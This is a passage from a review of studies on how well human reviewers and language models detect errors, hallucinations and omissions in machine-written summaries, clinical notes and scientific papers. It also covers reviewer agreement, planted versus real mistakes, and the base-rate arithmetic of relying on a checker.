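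Human review has also worked well in some settings. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Such errors may be easier to catch than those in the drafted replies, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence and a doctor who reviews a note of their own consultation can remember what they said.

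### Checking a summary against its source

Reviewers can miss many errors in a text even when they have its source. In *CARE* (2026), clinicians read medical documents beside summaries written by a language model and edited the summaries. Without help, they removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences containing hallucinations (unsupported content made up by the model). For other documents, chosen at random, the clinicians had software that flagged possible hallucinations and omissions, and they removed or rewrote 56% of such sentences. Rewriting a sentence doesn't always remove the error, so the clinicians may have corrected fewer than these figures suggest. The study did not compare machine-written summaries with human ones.

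Software can also help people find errors they would otherwise miss. In a study by Peisakhovsky and colleagues, a model suggested possible errors and people decided which were real. This raised the number of known errors across the whole collection of summaries from 1,627 to 2,131.

Some of these errors were minor. For instance, one summary gave the first names of two footballers when the source gave only their surnames. The names may well be right, and a reader has little reason to question them. In other cases the annotators couldn't decide whether there was an error, and the researchers removed 181 such summaries.

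The result is consistent with the prediction that a second reviewer helps most when they use a different method from the first. But nobody rechecked the same summaries without the model's suggestions, so we don't know how many of the additional errors a second person would have found alone. The study also had no human-written summaries for comparison and didn't test what makes an error hard to notice.

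When the models searched for errors without human help, they most often missed details that were true but absent from the source. For example, a summary might name the asteroid Ryugu when the source mentions only "an asteroid". The researchers replaced a sample of these details with similar but false ones, and the model they tested then caught 88.1% of the false ones. It had apparently accepted the true details because they matched what it had learned in training, without checking the source.

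This is almost the reverse of knowledge neglect, since the model relied on its knowledge when it should have relied on the text. It also suggests a risk in having one model check another. If both have learned the same false fact, the checker may accept it in the writer's text. The study doesn't test this directly, and its models date from 2024.

### Errors with nothing on the page

Reviewers also have to look for what a text leaves out. Unlike the errors planted in most of this research, an omission doesn't make any sentence in the text wrong. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that lawyers can check a quotation or citation in a machine-written draft, but can't find a missing precedent without redoing the legal research.

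The physicians' results suggest this is too pessimistic for some tasks. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Biro's study and reports that physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, a quarter to a third of each. The physicians could compare the draft with the patient's message, which describes the symptoms a reply should address, while a lawyer who reads only the finished argument has no such source. However, four faulty drafts are too few to establish that omissions and factual errors are equally hard to catch.

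Language models were clearly better at detecting added or altered facts than omissions in a study by Fox and colleagues. The models compared clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations, and the researchers checked whether each faulty note scored lower than an otherwise identical sound one. Across eight ways of setting up the task, this happened for 79% to 94% of notes with added or altered facts, but for only 50% to 63% of notes with omissions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

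Changing the wording of the instructions made the models flag notes more or less readily, but it didn't make them usefully better at recognising faulty ones. The models improved more when they listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of sound notes. Another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Both versions have a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.2, so the second found more omissions mainly because it flagged notes more readily.

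Like the suggestion that reviewers turn statements into direct questions, the method gives the reader a particular fact to look for instead of a general instruction to find problems. The experiment supports this approach for models but did not test it on people.

People don't always agree on which omissions matter. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians judged the ten most likely omissions that software had found in each of 25 machine-written hospital summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 of the ten, but both confirmed only 2.84. An organisation that uses software to flag possible errors therefore still has to decide what counts as an error.

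### Language models as peer reviewers

Scientific papers are a harder test because the reviewer has to compare statements throughout a long document. In the three studies described here, researchers put errors into papers from conferences or an open-access archive and had models review them. None of the studies compared these papers with machine-written ones, so the results show how well models check documents but not whether they check machine-written ones equally well.

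In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) put 145 errors into 55 conference submissions. Most were contradictions, such as a speed-up of 2.5 times in the abstract and 2.25 times in the results. Two older open models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. They found 22.2% when told to check the numbers in the abstract against the results and the descriptions of figures against the images.

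These instructions may have helped because, unlike a general warning, they named the things to compare. Alharbi didn't report how often the models raised false objections, so part of the improvement could have come from the models objecting more readily. When the models wrote reviews without seeing any figures, half of the reviews described figures anyway, so the models were certainly capable of inventing material.

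Newer models found far more errors in the test reported in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026). Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, but many were flaws of method or deleted information, as in the tests at medical journals, rather than contradictions. The table shows six of the systems. The last column gives the number of comments each system made per planted error it found.

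| System | Errors found | Comments on the ten papers | Comments per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 5.3 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

The systems that found the most errors generally made the most comments. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning made about 51 comments per paper, all of which someone has to read, and about seven of them identified planted errors. The others may have been useful, because the papers also had faults of their own, but Litvak didn't measure how many were mistaken, so we can't tell whether the best system recognises errors better or just objects to more things.

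Together, the 11 systems on Litvak's leaderboard found 93 of the 100 errors, which supports the prediction that adding reviewers helps most when they miss different things. Running the same model three times revealed no errors beyond those found in a single run. But the 11 systems often missed the same errors. If their misses had been independent, together they would almost certainly have found all 100. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion.

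### Planted contradictions and real mistakes

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) offer a test of whether success at finding planted errors carries over to real ones. They used language models to insert 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 conference papers, one per copy. Their own reviewing system reads a paper three times, first to outline it, then to study the details and then to write a review. They counted a contradiction as found if at least one of four reviews identified it.

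The researchers also measured how central each contradiction was. They used a model to map each paper as a network of claims and evidence, then counted the links between the altered statement and the nearest main claim. Their system found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims. Both their system and the three older systems they tested found fewer contradictions as the distance from a main claim grew.

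This agrees with the prediction that reviewers miss more errors in background information, although the readers were again machines. Importance may not be the only reason, because papers usually repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so a false version conflicts with more of the text. A detail about the equipment may appear only once or twice. The prediction about distance on the page remains untested, because distance in the network isn't the number of words between two conflicting statements.

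The researchers then gave the systems papers that their authors had withdrawn because of real mistakes. The researchers' own system identified the stated mistake in 16% of the papers. The figure rose to 26% when they also accepted comments about a similar problem. The older systems scored between 2% and 9% by the strict standard and between 5% and 18% by the looser one.

Part of the gap may come from how the planted errors are worded. In a check of 50 contradictions, human raters judged that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. An awkward fit could draw attention to the altered passage. It could also help human reviewers in experiments like these, making them seem better at finding errors than they are.

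But the real mistakes also differed in kind and subject. The reviewing systems were designed for machine-learning papers, while the withdrawn papers came mostly from mathematics and theoretical physics. One author withdrew a paper because of a flaw in a lemma, a minor result used to prove a larger one. Finding such a flaw requires following the proof, and the paper may contain no two statements that visibly conflict. The fall from 70% to 26% therefore doesn't measure how much harder real contradictions are to find than planted ones. The 70% also covers only contradictions in main claims, which were the easiest to find.

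The scoring also made it harder to get credit for finding the real mistakes. Teo and colleagues describe a review that questioned whether the faulty lemma was correct but didn't count as an exact match, because the author's explanation gave no details of the flaw. Finding a genuine mistake that the author hadn't mentioned could also earn no credit.

A checker's score on planted contradictions may not hold for an organisation's own documents. Suppose that half of the organisation's reports contain one serious error and that the checker never raises a false alarm. If the checker finds 70% of these errors, a report that passes still has a 23% chance of containing one (0.15 ÷ 0.65). If it finds only 26%, the chance is about 43% (0.37 ÷ 0.87), not much lower than the 50% before the check.

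An organisation could get a more useful estimate by testing the checker on old drafts in which people later found real errors. It would also need to include sound drafts, to see how many false alarms staff would have to handle. The estimate would still be somewhat optimistic if people found the old errors because they were easy to notice.
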